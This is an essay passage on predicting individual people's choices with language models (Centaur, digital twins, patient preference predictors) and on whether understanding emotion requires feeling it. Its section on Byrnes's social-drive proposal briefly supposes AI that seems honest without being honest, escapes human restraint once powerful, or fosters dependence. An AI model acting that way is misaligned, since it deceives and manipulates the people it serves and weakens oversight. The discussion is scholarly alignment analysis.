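The practical case for simple preference models is strong because developers have used them to train large language models, while richer models of value have barely been tried. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work well in narrow situations where people readily trade one thing against another, such as price against quality when buying groceries. They also argue that people who compare two answers to give training feedback are usually judging which one better follows the instructions, rather than which they personally prefer, so a score is a reasonable summary of their judgment.

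Preference models also give an adviser less room to overrule people. An adviser that sorts fears into endorsed and disowned might decide that the woman's refusal doesn't express her real values and keep pressing her to go. The risk is smaller if she sorts her fears herself, but the adviser still chooses which questions to ask her.

A ranking would be enough for much of what the woman needs, such as choosing an appointment time or comparing a home kit with a visit to the clinic. Even the calculation of V above is a simple utility model, and it works once she has said how much of her fear she endorses. Richer models of value are mainly an attempt to get that kind of information, which a record of her choices doesn't contain.

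## Predicting what one particular person would choose

The woman can tell an adviser how much of her fear she endorses, but only for choices she has already considered. For others, such as whether to use a home test or have aggressive treatment for an early cancer, the adviser has to predict what she would choose. She has refused nine invitations out of ten, so what most women would choose is a poor guide to her choices.

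### Five sources of information about a person

Researchers usually model an individual by giving a language model information about someone and asking it to answer as that person. The easiest information to collect is a demographic description, such as age, sex, education and region. Personality scores measure how anxious or outgoing someone is compared with other people. In a long interview, people can describe their lives and opinions in their own words. Records of past choices show how they acted, and past writing, such as emails and blog posts, shows how they argue and what they bring up unprompted.

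All this can go into the prompt, or developers can use it for fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on new examples. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention a model fine-tuned on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Its answers to new questions were convincingly similar to Dennett's. But they acknowledge that such studies concern style and argument. A model could sound like someone and still be wrong about which treatment they would accept.

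### Centaur and its critics

The best-known model trained on human choices is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly picks one of two slot machines and sees how many points it gives.

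The researchers held back a tenth of the participants and scored Centaur on their choices with the negative log-likelihood:

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ_t log p_t

Here T is the number of choices, and p_t is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made on trial t, given that person's earlier choices in the same experiment. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, which is equivalent to giving the actual choice a probability of about 64%. The original Llama scored 0.58 (about 56%), and psychologists' specialised models scored 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur also predicted choices well when the story around a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets.

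The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur because each model used the same settings for everybody. Psychologists normally fit their models to each participant, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Namazova and colleagues' main criticism is that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. In one of their tasks, the first of two options gives a reward 80% of the time and the second 20%, and after 50 rounds the odds swap without warning. A program that just repeats the player's previous choice will predict an adaptable player quite well, because adaptable players rarely switch. If the program plays by itself, it keeps choosing the losing option after the swap. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but in some runs where it played by itself,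 it never adapted to the swap.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play by itself and reported human-like exploration in a task where Namazova and colleagues found that its behavior clearly differed from people's. The two teams compared different statistics, so neither result refutes the other.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, which might include people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers. This test is odd, though, because the record after the order showed people doing something else, so a good predictor of people might reasonably ignore the order. Centaur's predictions also got worse without the real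 instructions, so it must have used them to some extent.

A more basic problem for an adviser is that Centaur's training data don't track individuals across experiments, so it never learned what a person's behaviour in one situation implies about their behaviour in another. Binz and colleagues list individual differences among the gaps in their data.

### Carrying a person over to a new task

For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected the missing data on how the same person chooses in different tasks. About 600 people in the US each completed several of 12 tasks, which involved learning from rewards, weighing risks and delays, finding structure in examples, or sharing money with others. The researchers then trained a small model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

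To check that the model was using information about the individual, the researchers sometimes gave it a different person's record, or no record at all. The table shows the negative log-likelihood (NLL) for people the model had not seen in training.

| Task to predict | Own record | Someone else's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from rewards | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risks and delays | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
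| Finding structure | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
| Sharing and cooperation | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The person's own record always helped most, especially with risks and delays. This is encouraging for medical advice, which largely concerns both. In tasks about structure, however, a stranger's record was nearly as good. Predictions also improved less for tasks the model had never trained on. On nine of those 12 tasks, the model beat the researchers' own version of Centaur, mostly by small margins. Deciding whether to attend a clinic differs from playing a slot machine much more than any of these tasks differ from one another.

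### Two-hour interviews

The most thorough test of interviews is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), whose revised analysis uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test and played five economic games for real money.

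Two weeks later, the participants answered everything again except the interview. People don't always repeat their own answers, so this second round shows how accurate a prediction could reasonably be. Claude answered as each person, using different kinds of information but never the answers it had to predict. The researchers also removed survey questions that closely resembled interview questions.

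| What the prediction used | Survey answers matched | Personality (correlation) | Games (average error, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

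Predictions based on the interview and survey together matched 72.8% of answers, about 92% of people's own consistency of 79.5%. That 92% overstates how much the predictions captured about each person, because always guessing the most common answer to each question matches 59.3% of answers, or 75% on the same scale. Demographics added almost nothing to that guess. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency, a substantial gain.

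The interviews helped mainly because of their content. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point when Park and colleagues reduced the interviews to bullet points, and by only 2.3 points when they removed a random 80% of each transcript. Sometimes the interview already contained the answer, and sometimes Claude could infer it. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

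None of this information improved predictions of what people did with real money. Guessing the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect what they do when something is at stake. Similarly, a woman could sincerely tell an interviewer that catching cancer early matters to her, and her answer might still not show what she would do about it.

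Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of this kind, and a fourth owns shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

### Digital twins in new situations

A digital twin, in this research, is a language model that imitates one real person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions, including 279 about personality and others that tested reasoning and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original people and compared their responses with their twins' responses on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job.

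To calculate accuracy, the team divided the average error by the range of the scale and subtracted the result from 1. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers matched differences between people on the same question.

| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
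| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Using more than 500 answers therefore made the twins no more accurate than using 14 demographic facts, but it did help them tell people apart. Peng and colleagues explain how both can be true. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. The twins might predict 3 and 5, which puts the two people in the right order but is still one point off for each.

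The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and income. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than the GPT-4.1 used in the main tests, and Centaur did worse.

Peng's results differ from those of Park and colleagues partly because the two teams asked different things. Park's survey questions concerned attitudes, and the simulations often had the person's answers to related questions, while many of Peng's studies put people in unfamiliar situations. Park and colleagues also checked whether their simulations had the same weakness. Given only demographics, a simulation agreed with a generic one 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. Given the interview and survey,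 it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic one 64%. An adviser would probably do better to ask about things close to the decision. A few questions about the woman's one visit to the clinic may help more than hundreds about her personality.

Both teams found that simulated people were too rational. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise describes twins that reproduced people's broad profiles but decided more like *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economics textbooks. If the same is true of medical decisions, a twin of the woman might well accept an invitation that she would refuse.

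### When the patient cannot answer

Predicting one person's choice matters most when nobody can ask them. Earp and colleagues describe S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops. Doctors restart it, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted treatment to continue.

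In many countries, relatives in this position must follow the standard of substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that it is right to follow that decision.

Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would choose. In a 2006 review of studies that asked patients and their relatives about the same hypothetical treatments, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that relatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 68% of the time. Earp and colleagues describe relatives as only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. On a yes-or-no question, 68% is clearly better than chance, but if 75% of patients would refuse a treatment, always guessing "refuse" would be more accurate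 than these relatives were.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the patient preference predictor in 2014. They wanted to survey a large population about hypothetical treatments and use the results to predict what a patient of a given age, sex, religion and so on would want. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the survey would also cover people's attitudes, values and experiences.

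Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version in 2024. They would fine-tune a language model on material such as the patient's emails, health records, past treatment decisions, questionnaire answers, or choices in games designed to reveal how the patient makes trade-offs. The model would predict which treatment the patient wanted, how sure they were, and how they wanted others to decide for them.

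The first results are modest. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that Starke and colleagues have since built a similar prototype with somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, which its developers describe as on par with or better than typical estimates for relatives. This doesn't show that the prototype is more accurate than relatives, because the 68% figure for relatives comes from different patients and questions. A fair test would compare the prototype and relatives on the same patients.

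Even a fair test would have to use people who can still answer, because nobody can check a prediction about S. If she recovered and could answer, the illness might have changed what she cares about. Patients' wishes also change in ordinary circumstances. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life care preferences unpredictably. A model could therefore reproduce exactly what S wanted a year ago and still be wrong about what she would want now.

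### Correct predictions and autonomy

Some philosophers object to predictors even when the prediction is right. Suppose the population survey shows that most young women like S would refuse artificial feeding, and S would have refused it too. If the doctors stop feeding her because of the survey, she gets what she would have chosen, but her own values played no part in the decision. The strictest version of this view, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, allows those deciding for her to use only the reasons and evidence she would have used herself. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* also argues that a patient's own values should guide the decision, rather than correlations with race, age or social class.

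The personalised predictor is meant to meet this objection by using S's own words and choices, but it does so only partly. Peng's twins had hundreds of personal answers and still responded much like models given only demographics. A predictor with access to all of S's emails might similarly rely on her age and sex, and her family couldn't easily tell.

Starke and Jox raise a related objection, arguing that respecting a patient requires understanding the personal reasoning behind their preferences, and that this understanding comes from knowing the patient and their story. Earp and colleagues reply that it depends on what "understanding" means, and that patients don't always reach their preferences by reasoning.

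People may also care about who decides. S might have wanted her husband to choose for her, even if a model would choose more accurately. These objections seem to show that respecting someone takes more than accuracy. Accuracy still matters, because giving S a treatment she would have hated would also fail to respect her.

Ballantyne and Style propose using the predictor to draft an advance directive while the person can still read and correct it. This avoids much of the problem, because the final text expresses the person's own decision. An adviser could treat the woman with nine refusals the same way, because she can say when a prediction about her is wrong.

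### Forecasting a refusal without explaining it

Suppose a model correctly gives the woman a 90% chance of declining her next screening invitation. The forecast is equally good whether she is afraid or has calmly decided against being screened.

An adviser also needs to know how a change in circumstances would affect a person's choice. If the clinic offered sedation or let the woman with nine refusals bring a friend, she might go if she had refused out of fear, but would probably still decline if she had refused out of conviction. A model given only how often she has refused will make the same forecast either way. It resembles the program that repeats the previous choice, which is wrong whenever the person switches and so would have missed the one time she went, the occasion an adviser would most want to understand.

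Several critics make this point about Centaur. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that it leads towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can fit behaviour well overall and still fail on the comparisons an experiment was designed to make. It recommends tests for which competing explanations predict different results. Behaviour alone can't establish a motive, so the offer of sedation is such a test only if the adviser assumes that it affects fear but not conviction.

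Looking inside the model may not reveal why a person makes a choice either. Asano and colleagues found that their model's activations contained information about how much risk a person would take in a card game, even when the model had only seen that person play a different game. This is good evidence that the model represents something about the individual. But their measure of risk-taking is based on what people chose, and someone may avoid risks because they dread losing or because they have calmly worked out the odds.

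Prediction can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products, each with ratings from four experts of differing reliability. They prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only to break a tie.

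The researchers turned this explanation into a formula and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the formula didn't. In these cases, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. A revised formula that weighed both considerations fitted the choices about as well as Centaur and was simple enough to understand.

An adviser could use a forecast in the same way. Suppose the woman says she stays away from the clinic because it is hard to reach, but a model that has usually been right about her predicts that she would also refuse a home test. Either the model is wrong or her explanation is incomplete, so the adviser could ask her what would put her off a home test.

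## Whether understanding an emotion requires having it

A model could predict that the woman will refuse a home test, and infer that she dreads the result, without ever having felt fear. Some philosophers would say it still doesn't understand her fear. Whether they are right depends on whether "understand" means predicting what she will do, explaining why she does it, knowing what her fear is like, or caring about it. A machine might manage some of these without the others.

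Psychologists also distinguish cognitive empathy, knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, feeling something in response. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* adds motivational empathy, which is concern for someone's welfare and a readiness to act on it. According to the paper, AI will probably become very good at recognising what people feel, but current systems lack affective and motivational empathy.

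### Using one's own mind as a model

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed simulation theory in 1986, and Alvin Goldman soon became one of its main defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who wants to guess her opponent's next move. She imagines being in the opponent's position, decides what move she would make, and expects the opponent to make the same one. She is using her own mind as a model of the opponent's, so she doesn't need a theory of how minds work.

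Applied to emotion, this gives an argument against machines:

1. People work out what others feel by running their own emotional processes on the other person's situation.
2. A machine has no emotional processes to run.
3. Therefore, a machine can't work out what others feel in the way people do.

The argument doesn't show that a machine can't understand an emotion in some other way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical "super-reasoner", Rosanna, who pictures a yellow banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision, whereas most people reuse their visual system. Rosanna isn't simulating, but her picture may be just as good, and a machine could reason about fear in the same way.

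In his recent version of the theory, *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025), Gordon describes how people find the cause of someone else's emotion. If someone looks frightened and we can't see why, we look around for something frightening, using the system that produces our own emotions. If a rival for an award looks elated beside a list of winners, we automatically read the list through her eyes. Goldman thought that people first identify a simulated feeling in themselves and then attribute it to the other person. Gordon considers this step unnecessary. He thinks the brain assumes by default that other people are responding to the same facts, and corrects this assumption when it fails to explain what they do.

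Gordon's main reason is that a brain doesn't need to store a general theory of systems like itself if it can use itself as a stand-in. This applies only to systems that resemble the people they are trying to understand. Even between people, the shortcut can mislead. A man who doesn't mind medical tests could put himself in the woman's place and conclude that she has nothing to fear. Gordon accepts that the shortcut needs extensive correction across cultures.

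The main rival is theory-theory, which holds that people understand each other by applying a largely unspoken theory of the mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* compares this to the everyday physics people use to predict how objects will move. If theory-theory is right, a machine could learn the same theory. The *Golden Balls* model, which has no feelings, is a small example. But that doesn't settle how people understand each other. Gordon notes that the researchers who developed inverse planning acknowledged that a simulation account would fit their data equally well.

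### Evidence from brains and bodies

Simulation theorists cite people who have trouble both feeling an emotion and recognising it. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, damage to the part of the brain that registers the body's internal state severely impairs people's ability to recognise emotions in faces. A patient known as S.M. lost the use of both amygdalae, brain structures important for fear. Snakes and a haunted house didn't frighten her, and she was bad at recognising fear in faces.

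Her case turned out to be weaker evidence than it seemed. In 2005, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that she rarely looked at people's eyes, and that she recognised fear normally when told to look at them. Her lack of fear had therefore not removed her ability to recognise it. Yousefi Heris also disputes the simulationist reading of the evidence on fear, disgust and anger.

In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people who can't feel pain. The participants judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without any visible or audible reaction. Personal experience may therefore matter most when the other person shows little. If so, a machine without that experience would be at a disadvantage when advising someone who says that nothing in particular puts her off.

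Gentry's *Constructing Embodied Emotion with Language* examines a similar argument by the philosopher Fred Adams about Moebius syndrome, a condition that paralyses the face. Adams argued against theories that people's concepts of emotion depend on their own facial movements. He reasoned that if these theories were right, people with the syndrome should be worse at sorting faces by emotion.

Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, in an essay reprinted as *Folk psychology* (2011), call simulation theory very implausible. One of their arguments is that if people predict others by running the same mechanism, their predictions should reproduce its quirks. In Ellen Langer's experiment, people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it, while those who hadn't wanted $1.96. Most people don't expect such a large gap, which suggests that they are applying a mistaken theory.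 A defender can reply that imagining having chosen a ticket is different from choosing one, so the mechanism received the wrong input.

Many researchers now think people use both methods. Language models may not clearly fit either account, since Claude appears to use the same emotion vectors for its own character and for other people, which resembles the reuse that simulation theorists describe.

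### What Mary would learn about fear

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts, although he later changed his mind. His argument, known as the knowledge argument, can be adapted to fear:

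1. Someone could know every physical fact about fear without ever having been afraid.
2. On becoming afraid for the first time, that person would learn what fear is like.
3. Therefore, knowing the physical facts is not enough to know what fear is like.

A machine that has never been afraid would be in Mary's position, however much it had read about fear. The philosopher David Lewis replied that Mary gains abilities, such as imagining and remembering seeing red, and doesn't learn a new fact. His reply may preserve the view that the physical facts are all the facts, but it doesn't help the machine much, because the machine would lack the corresponding abilities for fear.

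Even if this argument is right, a machine could have a lot of information about fear without feeling it. Mary knows every physical fact, so she also knows how people behave when they see red and what happens in their brains. Someone with equally complete knowledge of fear could predict exactly when the woman would refuse a test, and explain why. Real systems have far less information, but what they lack for this task is ordinary facts about her, such as what she expects to happen at the clinic.

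Human advisers also often lack first-hand experience of the emotion they are advising on. A nurse may never have dreaded a diagnosis, and a fear of dogs would tell the nurse little about what that dread is like. A former patient could describe it first-hand, whereas a machine could only pass on what former patients have written. The difference matters most for the choices L. A. Paul calls transformative, such as having a first child.

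### Values that grow from needs

Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, of AI's ethical risks, argue that machines lack something more basic than experience. Their argument runs from needs to values to emotions:

1. Important human values grow out of the needs of vulnerable, embodied beings. The value of trust, for example, comes from a need for relationships.
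2. Emotions are responses to what a person values.
3. AI systems don't have bodies or needs like these.
4. Therefore, they can't have human values or emotions, or genuinely reason according to them.

Danielsen and Roeser draw on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argued that a being that couldn't die couldn't be courageous, because courage is a way of facing the risk of death. They also consider the objection that machines do have needs, since an AI system trying to prove a theorem might need money or computing power, much as a person needs food. They reply that any values growing out of such needs would be very different from human ones.

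That reply is convincing, but the premises support only one of the conclusion's two claims. A machine without human needs may well not share human values, but it doesn't follow that it can't reason about them. An atheist planning a religious funeral for a relative can correctly judge which hymn would have mattered and which reading would have offended, without holding the values involved. Danielsen and Roeser could answer that this isn't "genuine" reasoning, but then "genuine" means something like "caring", and the argument is no longer about whether the conclusions are correct.

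Danielsen and Roeser's main example is the Dutch tax benefits scandal. An automated system gave extra scrutiny to families with dual citizenship and non-Western immigration backgrounds, and small mistakes led to demands for enormous repayments. Danielsen and Roeser think compassion could have alerted officials to the injustice. It might have, but people with bodies and needs built the racist assumptions into the system, and other people ignored the families for years. Danielsen and Roeser acknowledge that emotions can themselves be biased and need critical reflection. The scandal therefore supports having someone who cares about the families and has the power to help them more than it supports the claim that needs produce good judgement.

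*Why care resists coding* makes a related case about medicine, describing care as an embodied practice grounded in the vulnerability that carers and patients share. It objects mainly to AI that replaces human carers, and accepts that AI may be compatible with good care when clinicians remain responsible for interpreting the results and talking to patients.

### Whether care needs felt concern

The most direct argument about care comes from Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*. They conclude that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both", by the following steps:

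1. Clinical empathy means following a particular patient's changing feelings, guided by emotional resonance and a motive to help.
2. AI systems have neither the resonance nor the motive, and can only apply patterns or rules to a case.
3. Therefore, AI systems can't empathise.
4. An imitation would mislead patients and weaken the expectation that suffering people should receive human empathy.
5. Therefore, offering the imitation as empathy is wrong.

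Montemayor and colleagues argue that the doctor must attend to the patient out of concern, but they don't require the doctor to have any particular conscious feeling. They add that even a conscious machine might lack this kind of motivation, so building one wouldn't answer their argument.

They cite three benefits of empathy. Patients often hint at a worry before they reveal it, for example by saying anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and they say more if the doctor seems to respond. Patients also follow treatment better when they trust the doctor, which matters because they follow only about half of medical recommendations as given. Cancer patients who felt their doctor empathised while discussing the diagnosis coped better afterwards.

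All three depend on what the patient perceives. A doctor who faked concern well enough might get the same results, so the evidence can't show that the concern must be real. Montemayor and colleagues can still object that faking concern is wrong. That objection is good if patients believe a person is listening, but weaker if they know they are talking to a machine. In that case, the researchers accept that a system resembling a "smart journal" could help people reflect on their feelings, but they object to calling this empathy.

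They also argue that without a motive to help, an AI system could care for someone only by accident. This is less convincing. A pocket calculator has no motive to get a sum right, but its correct answers aren't accidental, because engineers designed it to produce them. Developers could likewise train a system to notice a patient's hints reliably. A stronger objection is that they might train it for something else, such as keeping patients talking.

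Part of the disagreement is about what "empathy" means. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which AI could plausibly do. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) argues that what an AI needs depends on how it is used. An AI care assistant may only need to be helpful, but in psychotherapy and long-term treatment of chronic illness, many consider it essential that patients feel truly cared for.

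### When knowing and feeling come apart

Studies of people with weaker affective or cognitive empathy suggest that a person can know what others feel without sharing the feeling, so a machine may not need affective empathy to have cognitive empathy. In 2010, Alice Jones and colleagues compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16, including some with psychopathic tendencies and some with autism. The boys with psychopathic tendencies reported less empathy for victims of aggression than the comparison group and cared less about what happened to them, but had no difficulty taking another person's perspective. The autistic boys had difficulty with perspective-taking, but their concern for victims was similar to the comparison group's.

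Montemayor and colleagues go further, saying that psychopathic patients are "very good" at cognitive empathy and asking whether an AI with only this kind of empathy would be a psychopathic machine. But reviews have found that people with psychopathy are on average somewhat worse at recognising emotions, including fear. They may also have some affective response to others. In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy while they watched films of hands touching or hurting each other. Their brains responded less than other people's when they simply watched, but much of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to empathise.

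Group averages are also a poor guide to any one autistic person, and some of the difficulties that researchers attributed to autism may instead come from alexithymia, which is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. Alexithymia affects about half of autistic people and about 5% of others. In a 2013 study by Richard Cook and colleagues, alexithymia predicted poor recognition of emotion in faces, while autism did not.

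People with alexithymia struggle to identify their own emotions and also struggle to identify other people's, which gives simulation theorists some support. But they do have emotions, so they may lack good concepts of emotion rather than feelings. A theory-theorist would expect weak concepts to make it harder to identify emotions in oneself and in others.

The findings show that understanding people's emotions doesn't necessarily lead to caring about them, so a system could become excellent at working out what the woman fears and remain indifferent to her. They are weaker evidence that one can understand an emotion without ever having felt it, because nobody in these studies lacked emotion completely. Someone with psychopathic tendencies has still been angry, pleased and probably afraid, and could draw on those experiences to understand other people.

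Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes in turn. If fear is whatever state detects danger, narrows attention and prepares for escape, a machine with such a state would have fear. Even if understanding an emotion required having it, machines could then meet that requirement in principle. Goldenberg and Gross set this sort of standard for emotions in AI. Jackson's argument partly challenged views like functionalism, since Mary could know everything about the role of seeing red and still seem to be missing something.

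### Damasio and the gambling task

The neurologist Antonio Damasio makes a different claim, that people need emotion to decide well. He based it on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One, whom Damasio called Elliot, still did well on intelligence tests after surgeons removed a brain tumour, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and divorced. Another spent nearly half an hour comparing two dates for his next appointment, then immediately accepted the one Damasio picked.

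Damasio proposed that bodily reactions, such as sweating or a faster heartbeat, mark options as good or bad and so guide decisions. Without these "somatic markers", a patient might reason correctly about each option but not feel that any of them is wrong.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to test this. Players start with $2,000 in play money and pick 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks differ.

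| Decks | Gain per card | Losses per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | +$250 |

In 1997, the team reported results from ten healthy people and six patients with this kind of brain damage. Before the healthy players could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, they began to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to pick from them. The patients had no such reaction and kept choosing badly. Three of them eventually described the good and bad decks correctly, but still picked from the bad ones.

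Tiago Maia and James McClelland re-examined the first part of this result in 2004. Bechara's team had asked players general questions, such as what they knew about the game. Maia and McClelland asked healthy players specific questions about each deck and found that they knew much more than the earlier study suggested. When players chose well, they could nearly always report enough about the decks to justify their choices. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Their good choices could therefore be explained without unconscious bodily signals.

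The three patients who knew which decks were bad may instead have had trouble changing course after a reward turned into a loss. The bad decks pay more at first, so players have to abandon an early preference once the losses begin. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, patients with the same kind of damage did as well as healthy people. So the task is weaker support for Damasio than its fame suggests, although Elliot's troubles outside the laboratory still need explaining.

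Even if Damasio is right about people, his finding may not carry over to machines. Brain damage shows what a human brain depends on, but another design could do the same job differently. Any system that chooses needs some way to rank options and stop deliberating. People may use feelings for both, while a chess program uses a numerical score and a clock. If the score counts as an emotion because it plays a similar role, then chess programs already meet Damasio's requirement.

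An adviser also differs from Elliot because it isn't choosing for itself. It can rely on the woman's own sense of how much each outcome matters, if she can tell it. If she can't, Damasio's patients suggest that reasoning well about each option won't show which one matters most to her.

### Giving a machine social drives

If caring requires something like human emotion, developers could try to build it in. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explores this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He has in mind a hypothetical future AI that learns in the way the human brain does. By default, he expects it to be a "ruthless sociopath" that pursues its rewards without any concern for people. Its programmers would choose its reward function, and Byrnes thinks the innate drives that make people compassionate are a good place to look for ideas. He would adapt two of them:

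- Sympathy Reward makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- Approval Reward works in the same way when the friend is thinking about oneself. In people, it leads to wanting others' good opinion, and eventually to pride in qualities such as honesty.

Byrnes would probably leave out the corresponding drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights. The two remaining drives, sympathy and Approval Reward, are supposed to balance each other. With sympathy alone, a powerful AI might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to a table with a heroin drip. Approval Reward should make it respect people's wishes and norms as well. Byrnes admits that nobody knows how strong each drive would have to be.

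Byrnes's proposal separates caring from having human emotions more clearly than most of this debate does. Both drives require the AI to have concepts of what people feel. One way to supply these concepts is to give the AI human-like emotions and let it build the concepts from those, which is close to simulation theory. Another is to let it learn the concepts by watching people, then have programmers find and label them inside the system. Byrnes leans towards the second, which wouldn't require the AI to feel what people feel. But he suspects that his preferred way of making an AI take pride in honesty might require human-like feelings.

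Byrnes raises most of the objections himself. The AI might sympathise with the wrong things, ignoring people or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People may also behave well partly because others could catch and shame them, and that threat would not restrain a much more powerful AI. Byrnes thinks that pride in being honest could survive such a difference in power, but only in certain set-ups. An AI that wants approval may learn to seem honest more easily than it learns to be honest.

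Training creates a further dilemma. If programmers keep correcting the AI's reactions with new examples, it may eventually meet situations where the labels on those examples no longer match what the programmers intended. If they stop, its old reactions may lose their meaning as its model of the world changes.

*… But People Will Never Forget How You Made Them Feel* (2026) describes another danger, in response to the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever's suggestion to give AI the disposition of a caring parent. Caring parents can be so protective that their children never become independent. An AI rewarded for caring might learn to make people depend on it, perhaps without their noticing. Sympathy Reward seems open to the same problem, because the woman's relief at skipping a test would count in favour of letting her skip it.

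Byrnes would prefer to build an AI that loves working out the truth and telling people, even when they disagree. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the alternatives he has considered seem worse. Nobody has built such an AI, so the proposal is untested.

### How far each argument reaches

The arguments have different consequences for a machine that has no emotions.

| Argument | Predicting and explaining | Knowing what it is like | Caring |
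|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation theory | Possible by other means, perhaps with more errors when people show little | Not possible by simulation | Not addressed |
| Knowledge argument | Possible with enough facts | Not possible from facts alone | Not addressed |
| Embodiment | Possible, although the machine wouldn't share the values | Doubtful without human needs | Doubtful without human needs |
| Felt concern | Possible | Not required for empathy | Not possible without a motive to help |
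| Damasio's argument | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed, since it concerns deciding well |

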